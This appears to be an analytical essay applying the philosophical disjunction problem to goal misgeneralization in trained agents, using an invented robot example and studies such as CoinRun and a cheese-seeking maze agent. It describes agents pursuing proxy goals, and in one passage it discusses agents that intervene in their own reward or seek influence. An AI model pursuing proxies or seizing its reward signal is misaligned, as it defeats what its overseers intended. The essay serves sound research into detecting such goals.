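# The Disjunction Problem for Learned Proxy Goals in Trained Networks

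## What the disjunction problem is and how it arises for learned goals

The disjunction problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of mind about what determines the content of an internal state, meaning what the state represents. If two kinds of thing can cause the same state, the state might represent only the first kind, and so misrepresent the second kind when that causes it. Or it might represent "the first or the second", in which case it is correct either way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the puzzle its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), as a difficulty for theories that explain a state's content by what causes it. Philosophers still have no agreed solution.

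The same problem arises for trained neural networks. Engineers may train a network to reach a *target* that is accompanied throughout training by something else, the *proxy*. Later they find a state inside the network that responds to each. The state may represent the target, the proxy, or "target or proxy", a *disjunctive content* that is correct if either is present. Finding out what the network is pursuing requires determining which of these the state represents, and a list of the things that activate the state is not enough to determine that.

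### Content, features and error

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, describe content as what someone thinks, believes, desires or hopes for. They separate two senses of the word "means". In the first sense, Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles. In the second, the sentence "Colleen has measles" keeps its meaning whether she is ill or well, so it can be false. Thoughts have meaning in the second sense, so a theory of content has to allow for *misrepresentation*, in which a state is wrong by the standard its own content sets.

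The words "its own" matter because a network can do something its trainers did not want without any of its internal states being mistaken. Similarly, a stopped clock disappoints its owner regardless of what, if anything, it represents. To find a mistake in the network, we first have to know what the state in question represents.

For a network, the states at issue are features. Each input produces a large set of numbers inside the network, its activations, and a *feature* is a neuron, channel or direction in those activations that researchers treat as one unit of representation. A feature "fires" when its value is high. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers also use "feature" for the thing in the world, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, which conflates the carrier of a content with the content itself.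 "Feature" here always means the carrier. Researchers can agree on which neuron or direction they are talking about without having settled what it represents.

### Why a purely causal theory leaves no room for error

Explaining a representation's content by its causes is attractive for two reasons. First, causes can settle cases that are hard for the older idea that a representation resembles what it represents. A photograph of one of two identical twins may look as much like Trudy as like Judy, but it is a picture of Judy because Judy stood in front of the camera. Second, causation belongs to the natural world if anything does, which suits philosophers who want to explain content without using words like "means", "true" or "about".

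The simplest version of the idea is what Fodor called the crude causal theory, in which a state means whatever reliably causes it. Suppose an animal has an internal state D that dogs set off, and the animal then encounters a fox.

1. Dogs reliably cause D, so by the theory D means *dog*.
2. One evening a fox in poor light causes D. The natural description is that the animal has mistaken a fox for a dog: D means *dog*, there is no dog, so D is wrong.
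3. But the fox did cause D. If causes fix content, then foxes in poor light have as good a claim to a place in D's content as dogs have.
4. So D means *dog or fox in poor light*.
5. The thing in the yard is a fox in poor light. D is therefore correct.

The same problem arises for any example, not just the fox. Every apparent error has some cause, and the theorist can make the error disappear by adding that cause to the representation's content. As Robert Cummins wrote in *Covariance II*, a chapter of *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989), "Misrepresentation is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content."

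Cummins gives two reasons not to dismiss the link from foxes to D as too unreliable just because foxes cause D only occasionally. (A *link* is a lawful tendency of one kind of thing to cause the state.) First, if we describe the circumstances of the error in enough detail, including the light and the angle, the link becomes reliable in those circumstances. Second, some errors are regular. A person who always mistakes shrews for mice has a highly reliable link from shrews to the "mouse" state, but is still making an error.

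A further step in Fodor's argument matters for anyone who works with statistics on activations. If content goes with correlation, and both dogs and foxes set off D, then D correlates better with "dog or fox" than with either one alone. A causal theorist who looks for the best correlation must therefore conclude that D means "dog or fox".

A "dog" state can have unwanted causes other than misidentified animals. Adams and Aizawa list a dose of LSD, a well-placed electrode, a brain tumour, and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes people think of dogs. They observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* that in the Fido case the person who hears the question has made no mistake, but the theorist must still explain why "dog" does not mean *dog or question about Fido*. The disjunction problem is therefore somewhat wider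 than the problem of error. It is the problem of determining which of a state's many causes are part of its content, and a wrong answer does the most damage in cases of error.

### From Stampe to Fodor

The philosophers Fodor was answering knew that the crude theory was inadequate. Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper on linguistic representation opened the modern discussion, used tree rings as an example. A tree adds one ring a year in normal weather, so the number of rings represents its age, but a drought can make the count wrong. Stampe proposed that the causes at work under normal conditions fix the content, and that whatever abnormal conditions produce can be an error. On this view, D's content excludes the fox because poor light is not a normal condition for seeing.

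Fodor found two gaps in this. First, suppose a wood-boring insect leaves marks that look like tree rings. Under normal conditions, the rings would have represented the tree's age. It doesn't follow that the insect's marks misrepresent the tree's age, since they might just as well represent the insect's activity. The second gap concerns the word "normal". Everyone agrees that a thermometer with a faulty tube gives the wrong temperature, because everyone knows what thermometers are for. But the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies slightly with both the air temperature and the wearer's body heat, and nothing seems to settle whether it represents the air temperature, with body heat as a disturbance, or the reverse. Fodor concluded that people can tell normal from abnormal conditions only for things that have a purpose.

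Fred Dretske, Stampe's colleague at the University of Wisconsin, started with the concept of information. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that something is a duck only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability that it is a duck is 1. This definition rules out false information. As Dretske (1983) remarked in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. To explain how beliefs can still be false, he turned to learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, correcting the child's mistakes, until some structure in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. Later the child sees an airplane and says "bird". The child's belief is false because an airplane has activated a structure that developed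 to carry information about birds.

This part of the old debate bears most directly on machine learning because it divides a system's life into a training period that fixes content and a later period in which errors can happen. Fodor called the move "ingenious but hopeless". His minor objections include that no sharp line separates learning from use and that the account leaves out anything innate. His main objection is that an airplane, which sets off the "bird" structure after training, would presumably also have set it off during training if one had flown past. So training linked the structure to "bird or airplane" all along, even though, by luck, no airplane appeared during that period.

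Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child. Fodor rejected this answer because it makes content depend on the teacher's intentions rather than on the link between the state and the world, and a theory of content was supposed to explain things like intentions.

In 1984, Fodor thought that only natural purposes could give errors and correct responses the same content, and that even then a state produced in normal circumstances would have to be true. He thought philosophers should accept this consequence if a workable theory required it. He soon tried another solution, asymmetric dependence. In the example above, this means that foxes would not set off D unless dogs did, while dogs would set it off even if foxes did not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* has a short account of it. Others built on purposes instead and developed teleosemantics,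 a family of theories that tie content to what a state has the function of doing.

### The same problem inside a network

Interpretability research, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, relies on much the same evidence as the causal theorists did. A researcher finds a feature, collects the inputs that activate it, and labels it by what those inputs have in common. Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that this kind of evidence, which shows what an internal state varies with, cannot settle what the state represents. They are arguing against the claim that large models come to represent one shared reality, but the point applies equally to a single feature.

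Suppose a network has a feature that fires for pictures of horses and also for a picture of a cow at night. The feature may be *mixed*, representing both horses and certain cows, or it may represent only horses and have fired for the cow by mistake. The same pictures make it fire in both cases, so we can't distinguish the two from a list of those pictures. A researcher who expects a horse feature to fire only for horses will conclude that this one is mixed and keep searching. If the feature does represent only horses, that search will fail even though the network has a horse feature.

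It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss every activation that doesn't fit a label as an error by the network. Some features probably are mixed, and a researcher who does this can keep a favourite label whatever the evidence. A usable method must be able to support either conclusion, that the feature is mixed or that the network made an error.

### Target and proxy

A *goal feature* steers the network's behaviour towards some outcome, whereas an ordinary detector registers that something is present. This adds a complication, because goals aren't true or false in the way that beliefs are. Williams and colleagues mention the standard contrast between believing that the house is on fire and intending to bring that about. An empty jar doesn't make a wish for coffee mistaken. But a person who wants coffee can mistake something else for it, as when they reach for the gravy granules.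 The disjunction problem for learned goals concerns whether apparent mistakes of this sort are in fact mistakes.

Training also makes the disjunction problem harder. The fox and the night-time cow appear only occasionally, and the ordinary cases still suggest a natural candidate for the content. But when a proxy accompanies the target in every training episode, the ordinary cases fit the proxy and the target equally well.

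This report uses an invented example from here on, in which engineers reward a delivery robot for reaching a charging station. In training, the station always stood under a green lamp, and green lamps appeared nowhere else. The engineers find a feature, F, in the robot's network and measure how often it fires on four kinds of camera frame, two of which did not appear in training.

| What the frame shows | F fires on | Seen in training? |
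|---|---|---|
| Station and green lamp | 98% of frames | Yes |
| Station alone | 60% | No |
| Green lamp alone | 90% | No |
| Neither | 2% | Yes |

The two kinds of frame from training can't help us choose between station and lamp, because F behaves on them exactly as a good feature for either would. The other two kinds help only a little. If F represents the station, it misses 40% of lone stations and raises a false alarm at 90% of lone lamps. That would make it a poor station feature, but a theory of content has to allow for poor features, or it rules out error again. If F represents the lamp, it does better, missing only 10% of lone lamps, but it raises a false alarm at 60% of lone stations. If F represents "station or lamp", it still sometimes fails to fire, but its only false alarms are at 2% of the frames that show neither. By the reasoning of the crude causal theory, F therefore represents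 the disjunction, for the same reason that "dog or fox" was the content in the earlier case.

Dretske's learning period has the same problem with the robot as with the child. Training contained no lone lamps, but a lone lamp shown to the robot at the end of training would very likely have made F fire. Unlike the child's teacher, the robot's teacher is a reward rule written in code, and it would have given no reward for reaching a lone lamp. Fodor's objection to relying on a teacher's intentions is therefore weaker here, although somebody did choose the rule.

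Suppose a corridor has a green lamp with no station under it, and the robot drives up to the lamp and stops. Assume for now that F helps steer the robot, which firing rates alone cannot establish. By the engineers' standard, the trip is a failure whatever F represents. By the robot's own standard, it is an error about what is in the corridor if F represents stations, but a success if F represents lamps. The second case is an instance of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal other than the one that training rewarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, describes an agent that ignored a coin after researchers moved it and went to the coin's old location.

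The repairs also differ. A robot that mistakes lamps for stations needs better recognition, and a sharper camera or a closer look at the empty floor under the lamp should make it turn around. The same camera would make a robot whose goal is lamps better at finding them. If F represents "station or lamp", the robot can see that there is no station in the corridor and still have reached its goal.

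## Listing the possible contents and finding inputs that separate them

The robot's engineers have so far considered the station, the lamp and "station or lamp" as contents for F. Before testing these, they should list every other content that fits the training data. A test can only compare the candidates on the list, so if the right one is missing, the engineers will choose whichever wrong one best fits the results.

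At least four more belong on it:

- The *conjunction*, "station under a green lamp". Every rewarded trip in training ended at both, so this fits the training frames as well as either object does. If it is right, F is wrong whenever it fires for a lone station or a lone lamp.
- A *proximal* candidate, such as a green patch near the top of the camera image. The network receives only pixels, and the lamp affects F only by changing them.
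- A *place or direction*. Suppose the floor plans show that every training station stood at the far end of a corridor. F may then represent corridor ends.
- *Whatever brings reward*. In training, the robot got its reward by reaching a station and never in any other way.

The engineers then need *separating inputs*, meaning inputs on which two candidates' verdicts differ. The table lists each candidate's verdicts for four scenes that never occurred in training. "Yes" means the scene contains what the candidate names.

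| Candidate content of F | Lone station, mid-corridor | Lone lamp, mid-corridor | Photograph of a lamp, mid-corridor | Bare corridor end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station | Yes | No | No | No |
| Green lamp | No | Yes | No | No |
| Station or lamp | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Station under a lamp | No | No | No | No |
| Green patch in the image | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corridor end | No | No | No | Yes |
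| Whatever brings reward | Yes | No | No | No |

F fired on 60% of lone stations and 90% of lone lamps, so the conjunction seems a poor candidate. The lamp result doesn't show whether F responds to lamps or to green patches, and nobody has yet shown the robot a photograph.

"Station" and "whatever brings reward" have identical rows, because under the training rule a station on its own would still have produced reward. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent rewarded for something satisfactory in the world may conclude that the sending of the reward was itself what satisfied people, and that "no observation can refute that". This argument concerns what an agent can learn from its own rewards. An outside experimenter can do more, for instance by giving the robot a choice between a corridor with a station and a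 corridor with a switch that sends the reward signal. The robot's choice is informative only if it has some way of knowing what the switch does.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had its past reward among its inputs. The agent was trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it while negative reward accumulated. This is evidence for "follow the partner" and against "whatever brings reward" as this agent's goal.

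Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* widens the reward candidate to a family of "fitness-seeking" motivations. The post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes these as aiming at influence in deployment, or at a close cause of it, such as reward. An engineer who lists "reward" should therefore specify whether this means the signal itself or what the signal leads to.

### Rivals side by side and rivals along one causal chain

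A station and a lamp are separate objects, and either can be present without the other. But a lamp and the image of a lamp are successive causes in one chain that ends at the feature F. The lamp is a *distal* cause, out in the world, and the pixels are *proximal* causes, nearer the feature.

Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* draws a similar distinction using neurons that steer a dragonfly towards its prey. The neurons might represent a mosquito, something nutritious or something black, and the same insect fits all three descriptions. Artiga calls this *vertical* indeterminacy. In *horizontal* indeterminacy, the candidates are different stages of the same causal path, such as the insect and the pattern of light it casts on the retina. Artiga sets aside disjunctions such as "mosquito or flying pig" as a general puzzle about which properties are natural, rather than a problem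 specific to theories of content. "Station or lamp" is harder to set aside because lamps, unlike flying pigs, were present in every rewarded episode.

To separate candidates at the same distance from the feature, an experimenter can remove one, move it, or change one of its properties. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives an example from the video game Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions had a correlation of 99.6%. Agents that easily beat the opponent in the normal game could not return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent. So the agents relied on the opponent's paddle, but they may still have been tracking the ball, using the paddle as a sign of its position.

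Candidates along one causal chain are harder to separate, because a lamp ordinarily affects F only through an image. An experimenter can present a photograph, which produces the image without a lamp. If F fires, a lamp isn't necessary to activate it. The experimenter can also change the image of a real lamp by dimming the lights or approaching from another angle. If F keeps firing across many angles and light levels, no single pattern of pixels accounts for it.

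Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* explains how Dretske used this second kind of evidence to argue for distal content. Dretske conceded that if a creature has only one way of detecting an object, nothing favours the object over the signal as what the creature's state is about. But if either the sight or the sound of a snake can trigger the same state, there is no more reason to say the state is about the sight than about the sound, so the snake seems to be the only candidate left.

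One rival content survives, the disjunction of all the sights and sounds that set off the state. A version of it also troubles Fodor's later theory. Dretske replied that some animals keep acquiring new triggers, such as a snake's smell, so no fixed list of stimuli gives the state's content over time. That reply doesn't carry over easily to a network whose weights no longer change, because it acquires no new triggers. Its engineers would have to appeal to the training period, when it did. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that theories that rest on information alone also have trouble here, because they attribute contents at the wrong distance.

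### CoinRun with the coin moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) reported the first published experiments designed to separate a trained agent's goal from its proxies. The experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. In all 100,000 generated training levels, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The target was the coin, and the proxies included the wall, the end of the level and the direction "right".

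For the test, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the enemies, generally ignored the coin, and went to the end of the level.

The rate at which an agent collects a moved coin can mislead on its own, because the coin may lie in the agent's path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved and jumped rightwards got it in 55.50%. They attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that treats the coin as invisible. Their trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that baseline predicts, so it may have been weakly drawn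 to the coin.

They also trained new agents on levels where the coin was sometimes out of place. Moving it in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. These results show the effect of changing the training levels, but the new agents were different networks, so their success can't show what a feature represented in an agent trained without moved coins.

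The definition of goal misgeneralization in the same paper gives a mathematical way to think about lists of candidates. It first asks whether the agent's path through the level, written τ, is more probable for something pursuing a goal than for a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions. If so, and if reward is low, the agent has misgeneralized. (*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the paper never defines "low".) The path then supports some goals over others by Bayes' rule. For two candidate goals $R_1$ and $R_2$,

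$$\frac{\eta(R_1 \mid \tau)}{\eta(R_2 \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid R_1)}{p(\tau \mid R_2)} \times \frac{\eta(R_1)}{\eta(R_2)}$$

where η is the probability of a goal, before or after seeing the path, and p(τ | R) is how probable the path is for an agent with goal R. On training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same path, so the middle fraction is 1 and the evidence leaves the odds where they started. A separating input makes that fraction differ from 1. A goal that nobody listed has a starting probability of zero, and no path can raise it.

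Langosco and colleagues did this calculation in a small grid world, treating every accessible square as a possible goal. They calculated a 0.9999 probability that paths reliably leading to the wrong square were goal-directed, and a 0.0674 probability for paths from a policy that had only memorized one route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

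### The wall, and two parts of one agent

The agent went right, but it might have been heading for the tall wall that had always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels whose end wall the agent could walk through. If the wall was its goal, the agent should have stopped there or come back. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it walked through and kept going right.

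Besides the *actor*, which chooses actions, the network has a *critic*, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The training procedure uses that estimate to adjust the actor. Both parts take their input from a shared set of layers that process the image. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate typically peaked when the agent stood just in front of the wall, but the actor kept moving the agent forward.

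So the actor had learned "move right" and the critic something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin". Attributing a content to a feature therefore requires specifying which output the feature feeds. A wall feature in the shared layers could strongly affect the critic's estimate but barely affect where the agent goes.

The same study also shows the limits of maps that highlight the pixels to which an output is most sensitive. The critic's maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the researchers cautioned that the coin might still matter somewhat. Comparing images with and without a coin gave better evidence, because only one candidate changed between them.

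### A yellow line and a missing candidate

Colour and shape belong to the same object, so they can't be moved apart like a coin and a wall. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random so that the agent couldn't rely on its location. They then gave the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n=102, excluding cases where it could reach the gem only by passing through the line). They concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape.

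Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, followed this up with more than 1,000 agents. They first noticed that the agents saw a shrunken image of the maze, in which lines vanished about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent may therefore have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

They redrew the objects to remove that difference, simplified the maze, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. The seed is the number that sets a network's starting weights and, in this experiment, its training levels. They also measured how often an agent steps on an object by accident. An agent heading for a line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time counts as a full preference.

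Most of the agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. If the agents were simply seeking yellow, they should have chosen the green line no more often than the red one.

The explanation lies in the proximal input. An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is high in red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would go to a green line, and one that used the red channel would go to the gem. To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put the objects on plain black backgrounds and offered a red line against a green one. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. How much an agent favoured green over red predicted how much it favoured the yellow gem over the red line, accounting for a little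 over half of the variation (R² = 0.56). Something else also affected the agents' choices, and some may have learned shape.

The original list included "yellow" and "line", and the test result favoured "yellow". But many agents were responding to a high value in one colour channel, which nobody had listed. The choice of channel varied with the random seed, so an attribution that holds for one trained network doesn't necessarily hold for others trained by the same procedure.

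### What a response to a lone proxy leaves open

We would expect the robot to drive to a lone lamp whether F represents lamps, or F represents stations and the robot is mistaken. Which content F has determines whether it is correct in that corridor, but may make no difference to whether it fires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* retells an example from Paul Pietroski that has the same structure. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state that red things trigger, so they climb a hill each dawn to see something red. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu would walk straight up to it.

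Pietroski took this to show that the state represents red. Ruth Millikan's theory ties content to the condition that made using the state beneficial in the past. On that theory, the state represents a place free of snorf, and the kimu at the flag are disastrously wrong. Both sides accept the same prediction about the flag.

CoinRun has this ambiguity too. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed position "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", but they also describe the learned goal as "move right", which implies that the agent was not pursuing the coin at all. They aimed to show that a plausible proxy goal existed, and they allowed that other goals might explain the behaviour.

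Moving the coin shows how the agent generalizes, which is often what someone deploying it most needs to know. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by the tasks that an agent's behaviour can be viewed as solving, and explicitly don't require any internal representation of a goal. To infer a feature's content from behaviour, we also need a limit on what counts as an error. Otherwise, any result that doesn't fit "F represents stations" can be dismissed as one.

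One reasonable rule is to call a behavior a mistake only if it has a source and becomes rarer when the experimenter removes that source. For the robot, the test is whether it errs less often after a closer look at the empty floor under the lamp. By this standard, the CoinRun agent's getting stuck at the wall doesn't look like a mistake, because the coin was in plain view. But this isn't decisive, since the agent may have been unable to recognize a coin anywhere except beside a wall.

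*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a different test, aimed at goals. Under this test, an agent intended an outcome only if it would have behaved differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. The standard CoinRun agent keeps moving right even when the coin is guaranteed, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end of the level if the coin is right in front of it, so it passes. The test works only if the agent can register the guarantee, so an agent that wanted coins but couldn't recognize a displaced one would also fail.

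Shah and colleagues try to close this gap by requiring that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task well after brief further training. If the CoinRun agent needed long retraining to find moved coins, its failure would count as a lack of ability. But brief training might teach an agent either to recognize moved coins or to pursue them, and success afterwards wouldn't show which it had learned.

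### How many separating levels training needs

Engineers who can build separating inputs can also train on them, so that pursuing the proxy earns less reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how many such inputs training needs. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal does worse than the best policy for the true goal by more than a set margin.

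Their first theorem shows why a few such levels may have no effect. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average, even if it fails completely on all the distinguishing levels. Training never finds the exact optimum, so suppose it may end at any policy within ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, it may end at the proxy-seeking policy.

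The experiments used three grid worlds in which a mouse searches a maze. When levels came from a fixed mixture, the agent in two of these worlds kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In one of the two, the cheese usually lay in a corner, and in the other, the mouse had to collect keys to open chests. In the third world, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, about 1% was enough. This world is the most similar to the robot example, with the dish in the role of the lamp. The 2% that worked in CoinRun falls between these figures, but Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller share above zero, so CoinRun's threshold may be lower.

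Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that heads for the dish instead of the cheese has high regret on exactly the levels where the two are apart, so choosing levels with high regret will show it more of them, without anyone having to name the proxy first. In theory, a policy that nearly minimizes its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralize anywhere within the space of levels. In practice, the strongest version of the method succeeded in all three environments even when only one level in 100,000 of the underlying mixture distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. That version calculated the best possible reward exactly, which engineers can seldom do. When the same method used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests maze.

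The method also depends on which levels it can reach and on whether the reward is correct in them. If the robot's simulator always draws a lamp above a station, searching for high-regret levels won't separate the two. If the training logs show that one episode in 500 had a station without a lamp, the engineers still can't infer that F represents stations, because a robot that drove only to lamps could have passed training with so few of those episodes.

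## Checking that the feature works as a goal and not only as a detector

So far the engineers have only assumed that F steers the robot. F may only detect green lamps while another feature makes the robot drive to them, and both could fire on the same frames.

### States that describe and states that direct

Philosophers built causal theories of content for states that represent how things are, such as the belief that a dog is in the yard, whereas a goal represents how things are to be. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be a shopping list or an inventory of what is in the bag. If the list and the bag don't match, the shopper should change what is in the bag in the first case and correct the list in the second. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Millikan calls a state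 *descriptive* if it is supposed to match the world, and *directive* if the world is supposed to match it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports no consensus on the literal meaning of the "direction of fit" metaphor. The metaphor might mean that the world ought to conform to a desire, or only that desires tend to make the world conform to them.

A crude causal theory fails for desires, because lack of water causes thirst, but thirst is a desire for water. Error also works differently for desires. If F is purely directive and represents reaching a station, any mistake that leaves the robot parked under a lone lamp lies in another state that represented the lamp as a sign of a station.

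### What makes a desire a desire for one thing

Fodor held that believing and desiring are two relations a creature can have to the same inner symbol. In the usual metaphor, a symbol meaning *there is water here* is a belief if it is in the "belief box" and a desire if it is in the "desire box". Its functional role, that is, what produces it and what it causes, determines which box it is in. The symbol has the same content in both boxes, so a theory that fixes the content of a detector also fixes the content of the matching desire.

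The engineers therefore have two separate questions to answer. They study F's links to stations and lamps to find out what it represents, and what F makes the robot do to find out whether it is in the desire box. If F means "station or lamp" as a detector, it also means that as a goal. But this account depends on the same symbol playing both roles. A trained network might use one feature to register stations and an unrelated one to steer towards them, and the steering feature would then have no detector content to inherit.

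According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that desires determine which outcomes drive reward-based learning. On this view, thirst is a desire for water because it makes water rewarding, so a thirsty rat repeats whatever brought it water. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder later developed this into a full theory, on which to desire something is to use representations of it to drive such learning. A creature could then desire sunny days without any tendency to seek or enjoy them, which critics find hard to accept.

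F played no part in the robot's reward rule. But many training methods also rely on the network's own estimates of future reward, like those of the critic in CoinRun. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes one of them, Q-learning, which adjusts its estimate after each action in the direction of

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here R is the reward just received, Q(s, a) is the estimated total reward from taking action a in situation s, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards. An action can gain credit even when R is zero if it leads to a situation with a high estimate. If F raises the robot's estimates, a turn that brings a lone lamp into view is reinforced before any reward arrives.

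On Dretske's account, therefore, the question about F becomes what F makes rewarding. The engineers can answer it only while the robot is still learning, by checking whether it repeats actions that make F fire. A feature that affects only the choice of actions would not count as a desire for Dretske, however strong its effect. This could matter for the CoinRun agent, whose actor and critic had learned different proxies.

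Butlin also shows why a learned link from a detector to an output isn't enough for a goal. Dretske's conditions for action require that an internal state correlate with something in the environment, and that the system learn to respond to the state partly because of that correlation. AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, meets these conditions. Some of its activation patterns correlate with pandas, and training connected them to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin proposes that a system must also produce outputs because of what they make possible later, which reinforcement learning teaches and AlexNet's training doesn't. The robot meets this condition, so it plausibly has goals, but F could still be only a detector, like AlexNet's panda patterns.

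Millikan and the philosopher David Papineau appeal to functions instead. For Millikan, a state is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. A state's function is, roughly, the effect of earlier states of that type that explains why the type persisted. A desire can have this function even if it is almost never satisfied.

In an example from Dennis Stampe, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a nervous tennis player believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault, and the belief makes her more likely to serve that way. The belief still isn't a desire to double-fault, because producing double faults isn't its function. Similarly, F might make the robot drive to lamps without having the function of getting it there.

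*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) uses the ends of desires to fix the contents of beliefs. A desire for water has the purpose of getting water into the body, and it fulfils that purpose even if the stomach then fails. If a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the purpose of doing so is some end E, then R represents the condition under which B would achieve E. This reverses Fodor's order of explanation, because the engineers must know the end before they can say what F represents as a detector. If the end is to reach a station, F represents that a station is there, even if lamps often set it off, but if the end is to get under a green lamp, F represents a lamp.

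A single state can also both describe the world and direct behavior. Millikan calls such states *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after Doctor Dolittle's animal that faces both ways. A hen's food call describes where food is and directs her chicks to come and eat, without the chicks having to combine a belief with a desire. Similarly, a bee may have a mark for nectar on an inner map of its surroundings. If the bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark both describes and directs. The two contents can differ, as they do in the hen's call, so engineers would have to solve the disjunction problem twice for such a feature, once for each content.

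### The cheese channels of a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first goal representation identified inside a trained agent's network. They studied one of the agents trained by Langosco and colleagues, a mouse that runs through mazes to reach cheese. During training, the cheese always lay in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others.

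The researchers first tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the routes to the two separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a few measurements, was right 82.4% of the time. It used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese both along the path and in a straight line. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when these distances were shorter.

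Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues different goals in different contexts, which would mean it has two goals and a switch between them instead of one disjunctive goal. They also inferred that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of pursuing it, because straight-line distance shouldn't matter to a mouse that has to walk around walls. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since leaving out the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%.

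They then looked inside the network, which has 15 convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns). About halfway through, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. When the cheese moved, the high values moved with it. CoinRun left open whether an agent that ignores a displaced object has failed to recognize it. Because these channels respond to the cheese even when it is displaced, that explanation is less likely when the mouse walks away from it.

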